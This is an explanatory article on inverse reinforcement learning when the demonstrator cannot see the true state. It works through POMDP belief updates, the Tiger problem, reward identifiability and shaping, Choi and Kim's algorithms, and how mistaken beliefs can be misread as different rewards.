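# Inferring rewards from agents that act on beliefs: inverse reinforcement learning under partial observability

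## How rewards are inferred from an agent that cannot see the true state

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent, such as a person, an animal or a machine, wants from what it does. Most IRL methods assume that the agent knows its own situation, but often it does not. For example, someone might walk to a shop on a public holiday because they believe it is open. An observer who ignores that belief will wrongly conclude that the person wanted to stand in front of a locked door.

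This problem matters in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because one way for a system to learn what people want is to infer it from their behaviour. People often act on partial information, and a system that assumes they are fully informed can mistake the effects of their ignorance for their preferences.

How accurate the inference must be depends on its purpose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an engineer who uses IRL only to copy a skill does not need the inferred preferences to match the real ones, as long as they help with the copying. Someone who wants to understand an agent's motives, or to learn human values, does need them to match.

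### Rewards, policies and beliefs

The usual model of a fully visible world is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, and a reward function. The reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each pair of state and action, and is taken to express what the agent wants. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each situation, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

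Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer has the rest of the model and either the policy of an agent (the demonstrator) or a record of its behaviour, and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour is optimal. Stuart Russell proposed the problem in 1998. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) quotes his formulation, in which the observer starts from measurements of the agent's behaviour, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment. The sensory inputs are redundant in an MDP, where the agent sees the state, but essential when the agent cannot see it.

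A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models an agent that cannot see the true state. It adds to the MDP a set of possible signals and a function O(s′, a, z), the probability that the agent receives signal z after action a has brought it to state s′. The agent has a belief b, which assigns a probability b(s) to each possible state s. A single best guess would leave out uncertainty that can affect which action is best. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe a robot in an office building that is almost certain it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. The robot may do best to look for a landmark before it goes anywhere, because it does not know which of the two floors it is on.

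After each action and signal the agent revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = [ O(s′, a, z) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ] / P(z | b, a)

The sum is the probability of each new state before the signal arrived, given the old belief and the action. The factor O gives more weight to states that make the signal more likely, and the denominator, the overall probability of the signal, makes the new probabilities add up to one. If the agent updates correctly, its current belief contains all the information from its past that is relevant to the present state. A policy in a POMDP can therefore map beliefs to actions without using the full history. The immediate reward the agent expects from action a is the average Σₛ b(s) R(s, a).

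In this field, "partial observability" can refer to the limited view of either the demonstrator or the observer. Here it means the demonstrator's limited view, and the observer's record is complete. A driver who pulls out because a parked van hides a cyclist is acting on incomplete information, and a POMDP describes the driver's situation. If a roadside camera loses sight of the car behind the van, the observer's record is incomplete, though the driver may have seen everything. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines IRL with perfectly observed behaviour and treats faulty perception as an extension. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) has separate sections on partially observable demonstrations, incomplete expert observations, and experts and learners who differ in what they can see.

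### The Tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the POMDP with a small example. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the door with the prize gives a reward of +10, and opening the door with the tiger gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1. It then hears either "tiger on the left" or "tiger on the right", which is correct 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem resets and the tiger goes behind either door with equal probability.

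The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left. It listens and hears the tiger on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged. The weight on "left" is 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 and the weight on "right" is 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. Dividing the left weight by the sum of the two gives a new belief of 0.85. If a second signal agrees, the weights are 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, and the belief rises to about 0.97. If the second signal disagrees, the two weights are equal and the belief falls back to 0.5. The belief therefore depends only on how many more signals have pointed left than right.

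If the agent believes with probability p that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100.

| Signals heard | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Open right door | Open left door | Listen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −45 | −45 | −1 |
| One "left" | 0.85 | −6.5 | −83.5 | −1 |
| Two "left" | 0.97 | +6.7 | −96.7 | −1 |

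An agent with one decision left should listen if its belief that the tiger is behind a given door is between 0.10 and 0.90, and otherwise open the door that is probably safe. Even at 0.85, when it is quite confident where the tiger is, it should listen, because the penalty for opening the wrong door is ten times the reward for opening the right one. Over a long run, where listening also provides information for later choices, Kaelbling and colleagues find that the best policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other. If the signals are right only 65% of the time, the required difference grows to five.

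When an agent that follows the two-signal rule opens a door, it picks the tiger's door about 3% of the time. An observer who knows where the tiger is, and assumes the agent knows too, can explain these cases well only by inferring that the agent sometimes wants to meet the tiger. Even from successful runs, this observer would naturally conclude that the agent values listening for its own sake, since a fully informed agent gains nothing from listening and is penalized for it. An observer who records the signals and runs the belief update alongside the agent needs neither inference, because the behavior fits an agent that wants the prize, fears the tiger, and is occasionally misled by the signals.

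To infer the rewards correctly, an observer needs to know how many decisions the agent has left as well as what it believes. With two steps to go, listening is optimal whatever the agent believes, because opening a door resets the tiger and the agent would have to make its last move without knowing where the tiger is. If an observer thought the agent had only one decision left and saw it listen despite a belief of 0.97 that the tiger was behind a particular door, the observer would greatly overestimate the agent's penalty for opening the tiger's door.

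When an agent updates its belief with a correct model of the world, the belief gives the true probabilities, so averaging rewards over it gives the true expected reward. Kaelbling and colleagues use this to explain why the agent is not rewarded merely for believing that it is in a good state, as it may appear to be. Choi and Kim's algorithms also assume that the agent's model is correct. If the demonstrator's model were wrong, it would be another unknown for the observer, in addition to the reward.

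### Why behaviour does not single out one reward

Even with unlimited, error-free data, and even if the demonstrator's beliefs are all correct and known to the observer, the observer may be unable to determine what the demonstrator wants. The question of identifiability is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one reward function, or at least one class of equivalent ones. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) formalises this by treating a data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data it would produce. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can distinguish R₁ from R₂. The ambiguity is harmless for some use g of the learned reward if any two reward functions that agree under f also agree under g. For example, an observer who only wants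 to compute an optimal policy for the same environment can tolerate any confusion between reward functions that have the same optimal policies there.

The difficulty is already present when the state is visible. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), characterised the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal in an MDP. Write Q(s, a) for the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the demonstrator's policy π from then on. The policy is optimal exactly when

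Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and action a,

that is, when no departure from it would pay. Each Q is a weighted sum of rewards, so a reward function that is zero everywhere turns every one of these conditions into 0 ≥ 0. Under the zero reward every policy is optimal, and it therefore "explains" any behaviour at all. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number also leaves the inequalities intact. A Tiger agent with rewards of +20, −200 and −2 has the same 0.90 threshold as before and acts identically.

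Inequalities also leave a range of rewards possible. Suppose a Tiger agent has one decision left, and the observer already knows that the prize is worth 10 and that listening has a reward of -1. If signals are 85% reliable, the agent's belief that the tiger is behind a particular door can only be 0.5, 0.85, 0.97 and so on towards certainty, or the corresponding values below 0.5. The agent listens at 0.85 and opens a door at 0.97. Any penalty between about 63 and 354 for opening the tiger's door would produce this behaviour. More observations will not narrow the range, because the agent never holds a belief between 0.85 and 0.97.

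Potential shaping is harder to spot than a change of scale. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that it preserves the optimal policy. It is easiest to write for rewards that may also depend on the next state. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, a "potential", to each state, and set

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent now gains the discounted potential of each state it enters and loses the potential of each state it leaves. Along any path, the gain on entering a state s′ cancels the loss on leaving it, because the loss comes one step later and is discounted accordingly. Over an endless run only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. The agent's actions do not change this amount, so it cannot affect which policy is best. The cancellation does not depend on the agent seeing the states, so it also holds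 in a POMDP. As a converse, Ng and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than shaping and positive rescaling may alter which policy is optimal.

A demonstrator who makes mistakes can reveal more about its rewards than a perfect one. If it picks better actions more often than worse ones according to a known formula, the frequency of its errors shows how much better it thought some actions were than others. This fixes the scale of the rewards and removes the leeway that a perfect demonstrator's choices would leave, but the ambiguity from shaping remains. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) presents the result, from earlier work in econometrics and machine learning, that two reward functions that depend only on state and action yield the same noisy policy if and only if they differ by shaping. More data from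 the same environment cannot remove this ambiguity.

That proviso matters because of what shaping looks like when the reward depends only on state and action. The next state drops out of the formula and its average takes its place:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The transition probabilities are now part of the reward. If they change, the cancellation fails.

A courier leaves a depot every morning by one of two roads and always takes the coast road. The coast road leads to a port and the inland road to a market, and from either place the courier returns to the depot. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The courier may like the coast road, with a reward of 1 for taking it and 0 for everything else. Or the courier may dislike it, with a reward of −8 for taking it, 10 for leaving the port and 0 for everything else. The second reward function is the first one shaped with a potential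 of −10 at the port and 0 elsewhere. Under it, a trip by the coast is still worth −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1 and a trip inland is still worth 0, so both reward functions fit the courier's behaviour perfectly.

Now suppose the authorities reroute the roads so that the coast road ends at the market and the inland road ends at the port. A courier who likes the coast road should stay on it, since it yields 1 and the inland road yields 0. A courier who dislikes the coast road but took it to reach the port should switch, since the coast road now yields −8 and the inland road yields 0.9 × 10 = 9. Two reward functions that were equivalent in the old environment therefore lead to opposite choices in the new one.

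Writing rewards in terms of the next state does not solve the observer's problem. Shaping in that form preserves the optimal policy in every environment, and it would give the trip from the depot to the market by the coast road a reward of 1 rather than −8. But nobody could make that trip under the old layout, and Skalse and colleagues show that behaviour does not constrain the reward for impossible transitions. Either number would therefore fit the observer's record equally well.

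This complicates the main argument for learning rewards. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, recommend learning the reward function rather than the policy because it transfers better: a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless but leave the agent's preferences unchanged. That argument applies to the agent's true reward, but the observer has only a reward that fits the old behaviour. In the courier's case, the observer would need a record from after the rerouting to tell whether the inferred reward is the true one.

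## Choi and Kim's method and its assumption of correct beliefs

In 2009 Choi and Kim extended Ng and Russell's algorithm to demonstrators that cannot see the true state, and in 2011 they published a fuller set of algorithms. They start from a POMDP that is complete except for its reward function, and look for a reward function that makes the demonstrator's policy optimal. The observer must therefore know the transition probabilities T, the signal probabilities O, the initial belief b₀ and the discount factor. Choi and Kim give spoken dialogue systems as a case where this is realistic, because engineers can estimate T and O by counting events in recorded conversations. But the engineers can't use such counts to decide how heavily to penalize a failed conversation relative to an extra question to the user, so they adjust the reward by hand until the system behaves well.

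The demonstrator's beliefs are not in the record, so the observer reconstructs them by starting from b₀ and applying Bayes' rule, with T and O, after each recorded action and signal. This gives the demonstrator's real beliefs only if the demonstrator started from the same b₀ and updated with the same T and O. Economists call this correct-belief assumption rational expectations. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a strong identifying assumption because the observer can estimate the real probabilities from data and then attribute them to the agent, which leaves one fewer unknown. Choi and Kim's experiments do not test the assumption, because they always computed the demonstrator's policy from the same POMDP they gave to the algorithm.

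### When the observer knows the whole policy

In Choi and Kim's first case, the observer has the demonstrator's policy as a finite-state controller, which is a diagram of nodes connected by arrows. Each node has an action and one outgoing arrow for each possible signal. The agent takes the node's action, receives a signal and follows the matching arrow to the next node. The best controller for the Tiger problem has five nodes. The agent listens at three of them, where it has heard "left" and "right" equally often, "left" once more than "right", or "right" once more than "left". It opens a door at the other two.

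A controller contains no beliefs, but the method still assumes that the demonstrator's beliefs are correct. The observer uses T and O to calculate which beliefs the demonstrator holds at each node and how much reward the policy earns, then assumes that the demonstrator's choices are the best ones given those figures.

The observer can check every departure from the policy in an MDP, which has finitely many states and policies, but a POMDP has infinitely many beliefs and policies. Choi and Kim therefore check only departures that last one step, and only at beliefs that the demonstrator reaches. Let aₙ be the action at node n and oₙ the rule that says which node follows each signal. The condition is

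Q(n, b, aₙ, oₙ) ≥ Q(n, b, a, o) for every node n, every belief b reached there, every action a and every rule o,

where Q is the expected discounted reward from taking the action, moving to the next node by the rule, and following the controller from then on. Each Q is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so every condition is a linear inequality.

For the Tiger problem, write L for the reward for listening, P for the prize and D for opening the tiger's door. Choi and Kim use a discount factor of 0.75. When the agent has heard one more "left" than "right" it listens again, so opening the right-hand door at that point must be no better:

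0.5492L − 0.4128P − 0.1364D ≥ 0.

When it has heard two more, it opens the door, so listening again must be no better:

−0.4654L + 0.4360P + 0.0294D ≥ 0.

If the observer knew that L is −1 and P is 10, any penalty between about 34 and 164 for the tiger's door would satisfy these inequalities.

The main difficulty is the number of alternatives to check. If a controller has N nodes and there are Z possible signals, there are N^Z rules for moving between nodes, because each signal could lead to any node. Two of Choi and Kim's three ways of generating the alternatives are the Q-function method and the dynamic programming method. The Q-function method uses a separate list for each node, while the dynamic programming method uses a single list of possible new nodes for the whole controller. The dynamic programming method relies on a theorem that if a controller is not optimal, adding nodes from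 this list will raise its value for at least one belief without lowering it for any other.

The third method uses the witness theorem, which Kaelbling and colleagues proved for solving POMDPs. If a set of nodes with the same action is missing a useful node, then redirecting one arrow of a node already in the set also gives an improvement at some belief. The observer can therefore check changes to one arrow at a time, and needs the longer list only for actions that the demonstrator never takes.

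| Method | Alternatives, for N nodes, A actions and Z signals | Tiger | Heaven/Hell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-function | N × A × N^Z | 375 | 4.63 × 10¹⁵ |
| Dynamic programming | A × N^Z | 75 | 2.57 × 10¹⁴ |
| Witness theorem | at most N² × Z, if the policy uses every action | 39 | 3,260 |

Heaven/Hell is a small maze in which one of two positions is heaven and the other is hell, and the agent can find out which is which by first visiting a priest. The demonstrator's controller has 18 nodes, and there are 11 signals. Only the witness method could handle the problem, and it took about six seconds.

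### Choosing one reward from many

As in an MDP, infinitely many reward functions satisfy the inequalities. Choi and Kim choose among them with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. It maximises

(sum of the margins by which the policy beats the alternatives) − λ × (sum of the absolute values of the rewards),

with a cap on the size of any reward. The first term favours rewards under which departing from the policy would be costly. The second favours rewards that are mostly zero, and λ sets its weight. Both terms are the observer's preferences. Neither is evidence about what the demonstrator wants.

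In the Tiger problem, the program gave listening a reward of 0, although the true reward is −1. This difference is harmless, because potential shaping with the same potential in every state adds a constant to every reward. After Choi and Kim used shaping to bring listening back to −1, the reward was 5.68 for the prize and −100 for the tiger's door. Given the other two values, 5.68 is the smallest prize that satisfies the second inequality above, so an agent with this reward function is indifferent between opening a door after two matching signals and listening again. Linear programs tend to give such answers because they have solutions at the corners of the permitted region, where some of the inequalities hold with equality. That may be why Choi and Kim found that numerical errors often affected whether the policy was optimal for the learned reward.

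In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, Krishnamurthy (2025) recommends estimating the whole set of reward functions that fit the data and making predictions from that set, rather than picking a single reward function.

Choi and Kim also use the Tiger problem to show that a reward function's numerical distance from the truth is a poor guide to how good it is. They compare the reward function they learned with one that they made up:

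| Reward function | Listen | Prize | Tiger | Distance from true reward | True value of its optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −1 | 10 | −100 | 0 | 1.93 |
| Learned | −1 | 5.68 | −100 | 6.10 | 1.93 |
| Made up | 3.05 | 10 | −100 | 5.73 | 1.02 |

The made-up function is closer to the true reward function, but it rewards listening instead of penalizing it, and its optimal policy earns about half as much. Choi and Kim therefore judge a learned reward function by how much true reward its optimal policy earns.

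The method passed this test in four of five problems, but it can pass without finding the true reward. In one problem, an agent moves along a row of four squares and earns a reward for any action on the goal square. The demonstrator always moved left from there, so the algorithm assigned a reward to moving left from the goal and none to moving right. The learned reward leads to the same policy as the true one in this maze, but in a maze where the agent could not move left from the goal, the learned reward would give it no reason to go there.

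The method failed in Rock Sample, where a rover with a noisy sensor has to decide which of three rocks are worth sampling. The demonstrator's policy was optimal for the learned reward function, as the method requires. But on the true reward, the demonstrator's policy was worth 21.11, and the policy that Choi and Kim computed from the learned function was worth 13.42 less. The two policies were tied under the learned function, so computing an optimal policy from it could return either one. The linear program allows such ties because it maximises the sum of the margins, so a large margin over one alternative can make up for no margin over another. Choi and Kim had tried maximising the smallest margin instead, but this worked less well, since it may fail when several policies are optimal. They think the failure in Rock Sample probably comes from the rule for choosing among the permitted rewards.

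Choi and Kim also acknowledge that their inequalities are necessary but not sufficient. The true reward function must satisfy them if the demonstrator is optimal, but a reward function can satisfy them without making the demonstrator's policy optimal. A better policy might use nodes that the demonstrator's controller lacks, or be better only at beliefs that the demonstrator never reaches.

### When the observer has only a record of behaviour

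More often, the observer has a record of the agent's actions and signals but not its controller. The observer first rebuilds the agent's sequence of beliefs from this record. Choi and Kim assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s, a) = α₁φ₁(s, a) + … + α_dφ_d(s, a), so the observer then has to find the weights α. A feature might be 1 when a robot is in a dangerous place and 0 otherwise.

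For any policy π, let μ(π) be the list of its feature expectations, the expected discounted total of each feature. While the true state is hidden, the observer averages the features over the belief. The value of a policy is then α · μ(π). Choi and Kim adapt a procedure that Abbeel and Ng devised for MDPs:

1. Guess the weights α.
2. Solve the POMDP with those weights to get an optimal policy.
3. Calculate that policy's feature expectations and compare them with the demonstrator's, which the observer estimates from the record.
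4. Find new weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin, and return to step 2.

The loop stops when the margin is close to zero or after a set number of rounds. The observer keeps the weights whose policy has feature expectations closest to the demonstrator's.

If two policies have nearly equal feature expectations, they have nearly equal values under any weights of limited size, including the true weights. The learned policy will therefore perform about as well as the demonstrator's even if the learned weights are wrong. This is enough for copying a skill, but it does not guarantee that the learned reward function will be similar to the true one; Choi and Kim say only that they hope it will be.

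Choi and Kim tested the procedure on 2,000 simulated trajectories per problem, comparing two versions that use feature expectations with a simpler one that compares the values of policies. On every problem except Rock Sample, the first two versions found policies as valuable as the demonstrator's. The simpler version sometimes did much worse, because badly wrong weights can make two very different policies look almost equally valuable.

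In Rock Sample, the results depended heavily on what the observer already knew about the reward. With about a dozen features that matched the structure of the true reward, all three versions found policies worth between 20.05 and 20.84, close to the demonstrator's 21.11. With 1,024 features chosen without assuming that structure, the values fell to 17.83 and 19.05 for the versions using feature expectations, and to −26.42 for the simpler version.

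The procedure is also slow because every round requires solving a POMDP. Solving POMDPs took 79% of the computing time on average, and more than 95% in 11 of the 27 combinations of problem, features and algorithm. Guessed rewards make this step slower still, because they often have more complicated optimal policies than the rewards people write by hand. The largest problem had 129 states, and the slowest runs on it took over eight hours.

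### Larger problems and additional information

Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information*, keep the rebuilt beliefs but change how the observer chooses among the many policies that can match the demonstrator's feature expectations. The observer chooses the policy with the greatest causal entropy, the one whose actions are as random as possible given what has happened so far. This avoids attributing patterns to the demonstrator that the data do not support. They argue that it also handles a demonstrator's mistakes better than margins do.

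They also let the observer specify part of the task in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen always, eventually or until something else happens. In a maze, for example, the learned policy had to avoid the traps with a probability of at least 0.9. The later version, *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023), includes a game in which the agent must reach an exit without two patrolling players detecting it. The algorithm could not learn the task from demonstrations alone, but succeeded when it also had the specification. The person who wrote the specification supplied the extra information, so this result is not evidence that the demonstrations identify the reward.

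Some demonstrators in these tests could see the full state, while the learner could not. This reduced the reward earned by memoryless policies without a specification by 57%, but policies with a specification were almost unaffected. The drop can't be attributed only to errors in the learned reward because, as Djeumou and colleagues point out, a learner with a limited view may be unable to act like a fully informed demonstrator even if it knows the true reward.

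To solve POMDPs faster, they replace the hard problem with a series of linear approximations and reach a policy that is at least locally optimal. Within an hour, this produced policies for two problems with known rewards, one with 19,797 states and the other with 36,361. When they learned a reward for a simulated ground robot from ten demonstrations, the model had 3,350 states, still about 26 times as many as Choi and Kim's largest.

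### When the observer does not know the dynamics

Chang, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, ask whether an observer who knows neither the reward nor the hidden dynamics can recover both from actions and signals. By hidden dynamics they mean the transition and signal probabilities together. In their model, each action also brings the agent a random extra reward that the observer cannot see. Under a standard assumption about these extras, an agent with belief b chooses action a with probability

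π(a | b) = exp Q(b, a) / Σₐ′ exp Q(b, a′).

The observer first finds the dynamics that best explain the signals, then uses them to reconstruct the agent's beliefs, and finally finds the rewards that best explain the actions. The correct-belief assumption enters at the second step, where the observer uses the same probabilities for the world and for the agent's view of it. The observer no longer needs to know the dynamics in advance, but the method still assumes that the agent does.

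Chang and colleagues prove that the data then determine the dynamics and the remaining rewards uniquely, provided that the observer knows five things:

- The agent's initial belief, from which the observer calculates all the later ones. This matters less as the record grows, because each new signal reduces the effect of the starting point. In a simulation, eight periods of data were enough to bring the estimated dynamics within 0.1 of the truth, whatever initial belief the observer assumed.
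- The number of hidden states. Whether the observer can do without this is an open question.
- The discount factor. Someone who replaces a machine early may think breakdowns are very costly, or may just care more about the future.
- The distribution of the random extras, which lets the observer convert the frequency of each choice into a difference in value.
- The rewards of one action in every state. Choices reveal only how actions compare, and shaping can use this freedom to change one number per state. Fixing one reward per state removes it.

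The proof also excludes dynamics in which the agent's updated belief does not depend on its previous belief. The data must cover enough different beliefs, because the signals that follow a single belief reveal only an average over the hidden states.

The last condition on the list is the hardest to justify in practice. Rawat and Rust warn that if the observer assumes the wrong values, the estimated rewards can fit the behaviour perfectly and still be wrong, and may mispredict what the agent would do if the environment changed.

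Chang and colleagues applied their method to a well-known set of records on when a manager replaced bus engines. Earlier work by Rust treated mileage as the full state. Chang and colleagues added a hidden condition, good or bad, that mileage only partly reveals. Their model's log-likelihood, which measures how well it fits the data, was −3,819, compared with −4,495 for Rust's. They describe this as a 17.7% improvement. The gap of 676 is far larger than a handful of extra parameters could explain. According to the model, maintaining an engine with 300,000 miles costs about $28 a month if its condition is good and $120 if it is bad, though the estimate for good engines is very imprecise.

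This is good evidence that the buses had a hidden condition that mattered, but weaker evidence about the manager's preferences, because nobody knows the true rewards and the model is built on the assumption that the manager judged the engines correctly. Instead of fixing the rewards of one action, Chang and colleagues assumed here that maintenance costs rise in proportion to mileage and that a replacement costs the same whatever the engine's condition.

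### Watching the agent in a second environment

An observer can also narrow down the reward by watching the same agent in a second environment. Rawat and Rust report a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that observing an agent in two environments identifies its reward up to a constant if the environments' transition probabilities differ enough. The result applies to agents that can see the state. It holds because, to fit the agent's behavior, a false reward function must be a shaped version of the true one in both environments.

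The courier from the previous section shows what "differ enough" means. Suppose the courier makes occasional mistakes, in a way the observer understands, and the observer has records from before and after the authorities swapped the ends of the two roads. The observer can then tell whether the courier likes the coast road or only wanted to reach the port, but not whether the courier dislikes the depot. In both layouts the courier leaves the depot one day and returns the next, so a penalty for each departure and a reward 0.9 times as large for each return cancel out whichever road the courier takes. Records from a third layout, in which the coast road loops back to the depot, would show whether the courier dislikes the depot.

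All of this assumes that the courier knows about the changes. A courier who wants to reach the port but has not heard that the coast road now ends at the market will keep taking that road, and the observer will wrongly conclude that the courier likes it.

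## Demonstrators with mistaken beliefs

The courier who has not heard about the new roads misleads the observer because the observer assumes the courier knows about them. A variant of the Tiger problem shows how large such an error can be. The agent hears one signal, then either opens a door or walks away for a reward of 0. The signal is right 85% of the time, but the agent thinks it is right 95% of the time. The agent hears the tiger on the left, so it believes with probability 0.95 that the right-hand door is safe. It expects a reward of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 from opening that door, so it does.

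The observer knows that the prize is worth 10 and wants to work out the penalty x for meeting the tiger. If the observer assumes that the agent knows the true reliability, opening the door makes sense only if 0.85 × 10 − 0.15x ≥ 0, so the observer concludes that the penalty is at most 56.7, when it is really 100. A machine that used this estimate and the true reliability of 85% would open the door on the agent's behalf. At the true penalty, opening the door is worth 8.5 − 15 = −6.5, which is worse than walking away.

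More observations of the same kind will not expose the mistake. Suppose that on some days the agent hears nothing and walks away. Any penalty between 10 and 56.7 can explain everything the agent does, so the observer has no reason to suspect that the agent's beliefs are wrong.

### How a wrong belief passes for a different reward

The example is a case of a general confound. Suppose the agent holds belief b, the observer thinks it holds belief q, and b and q rule out the same states. Take the agent's true reward function R and define

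R′(s, a) = R(s, a) · b(s) / q(s).

The expected reward of action a under q and R′ is Σₛ q(s) R(s, a) b(s) / q(s) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a), which is what the agent expects under its actual belief b and reward R. In the example, R′ multiplies the prize by 0.95/0.85, giving about 11.2, and the penalty by 0.05/0.15, giving about 33.3. An agent with those rewards and a belief of 0.85 also expects 4.5 from opening the door.

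If the agent is wrong about the signals, the ratio b(s)/q(s) changes with each signal it hears, so a single R′ cannot reproduce its expected rewards at every belief. A wrong starting belief is harder to detect. Suppose the hidden fact never changes, and the agent and the observer agree on how the signals depend on it, but the agent starts from belief b₀ and the observer assumes q₀. Let V(π, s) be the expected total reward of policy π if the hidden fact is s. The agent prefers policies with a higher Σₛ b₀(s) V(π, s). Now multiply every reward in state s by b₀(s)/q₀(s). Because s stays the same throughout, this multiplies V(π, s) by the same number, and

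Σₛ q₀(s) · [b₀(s)/q₀(s)] · V(π, s) = Σₛ b₀(s) V(π, s).

Every policy keeps its value, so the ranking of policies stays the same. However much optimal behaviour observers see, they cannot tell whether the agent has an unusual starting belief or unusual rewards.

Suppose, for example, that the tiger stays where it is, and that the agent can listen as often as it likes before it opens a door or walks away. The agent starts out 70% sure that the tiger is on the left, and the observer assumes 50%. The two reward functions below then lead to the same behaviour:

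| | Listen | Open right door | Open left door | Walk away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, tiger on left | −1 | 10 | −100 | 0 |
| True reward, tiger on right | −1 | −100 | 10 | 0 |
| Inferred reward, tiger on left | −1.4 | 14 | −140 | 0 |
| Inferred reward, tiger on right | −0.6 | −60 | 6 | 0 |

The agent only thinks that the tiger is more likely to be on the left, but the observer concludes that the agent cares more about what happens in that case.

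An observer who knows more about the rewards can rule out one of the tied explanations. If walking away is worth 0 and listening has the same reward wherever the tiger is, the inferred rewards in the table cannot be right. The observer needs both facts if later rewards are discounted, because potential shaping could otherwise make the two listening rewards equal. Even with both facts, the observer may miss a small error about the starting belief, because optimal choices fit a range of rewards.

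A hidden state that changes also helps. If the tiger sometimes switches rooms at random, the agent's belief and the belief the observer attributes to it move closer together, so the fixed multipliers 1.4 and 0.6 no longer cancel the difference between the two beliefs.

The agent's mistakes are another clue, though only as reliable as the observer's formula for how they arise. Before the first signal, the agent expects to hear "left" with probability 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.64, while the observer's assumed starting belief gives 0.5. Once the agent has heard "left", the inferred rewards make every difference in value between actions 0.64/0.5 = 1.28 times as large as it is for the agent. After "right", the factor is 0.72. An agent that always picks the best action makes the same choices either way. But an agent that errs more often when two actions are close in value will err more than the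 observer predicts after "left", and less after "right".

Decision theorists knew the problem as state-dependent utility long before it came up in IRL. Someone who pays a high price for fire insurance may think a fire is likely, or may expect to need money more after one. In *State-Dependent Utilities*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) showed that the same preferences between gambles can fit many combinations of probabilities and utilities. In one of their examples, an agent bets on a future exchange rate between dollars and yen. A prize with a fixed value in dollars has a varying value in yen, so the probabilities an observer infers from the bets depend on which currency the observer assumes has a constant value.

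### Attempts to infer beliefs and rewards together

People infer both desires and beliefs from behaviour all the time. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) studied how people do this in *Rational Quantitative Attribution of Beliefs, Desires and Percepts in Human Mentalizing*. They showed participants a hungry student on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. In one scene, the student can see a Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck until he can see a Lebanese truck in the far spot, then turns back and eats Korean food. Most people conclude that he wanted the Mexican truck and thought it might be in the far spot. Baker and colleagues modelled the student as a POMDP planner with unknown desires and an unknown starting belief, and used Bayes' rule to infer both from his path. The model's inferences were close to people's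 judgements, more so for desires than for beliefs.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) model agents that may have false beliefs and may also give in to temptation because they overvalue immediate rewards. The observer starts with a probability for every combination of preferences, beliefs, and levels of impatience and random error, then updates these probabilities after seeing where the agent walks.

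In one episode from Evans and colleagues, an agent takes a long route to a vegetarian café and passes a noodle shop that is closed. It may have been avoiding a tempting donut shop on the shorter route, or it may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. Evans and colleagues found that the inferred belief and preference depend on each other. An agent that was confident the shop was open would be most likely to take this route if it liked noodles a lot. If the agent thought the shop was closed, the route is not evidence of how much it likes noodles.

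Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this route, and another 31 to explain why an agent went to the farther of two donut shops. Participants suggested, for instance, that the second agent did not know the nearer shop was open, or that it liked the farther one better. In both cases, the same three kinds of explanation ranked highest for the model and the participants, with false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation for both.

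This shows that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but not that either are correct, because the agents were drawings on a grid with no true preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority. The method also needs a starting probability for each combination of belief and preference, and when two combinations predict the same route, the choice between them depends only on those starting probabilities.

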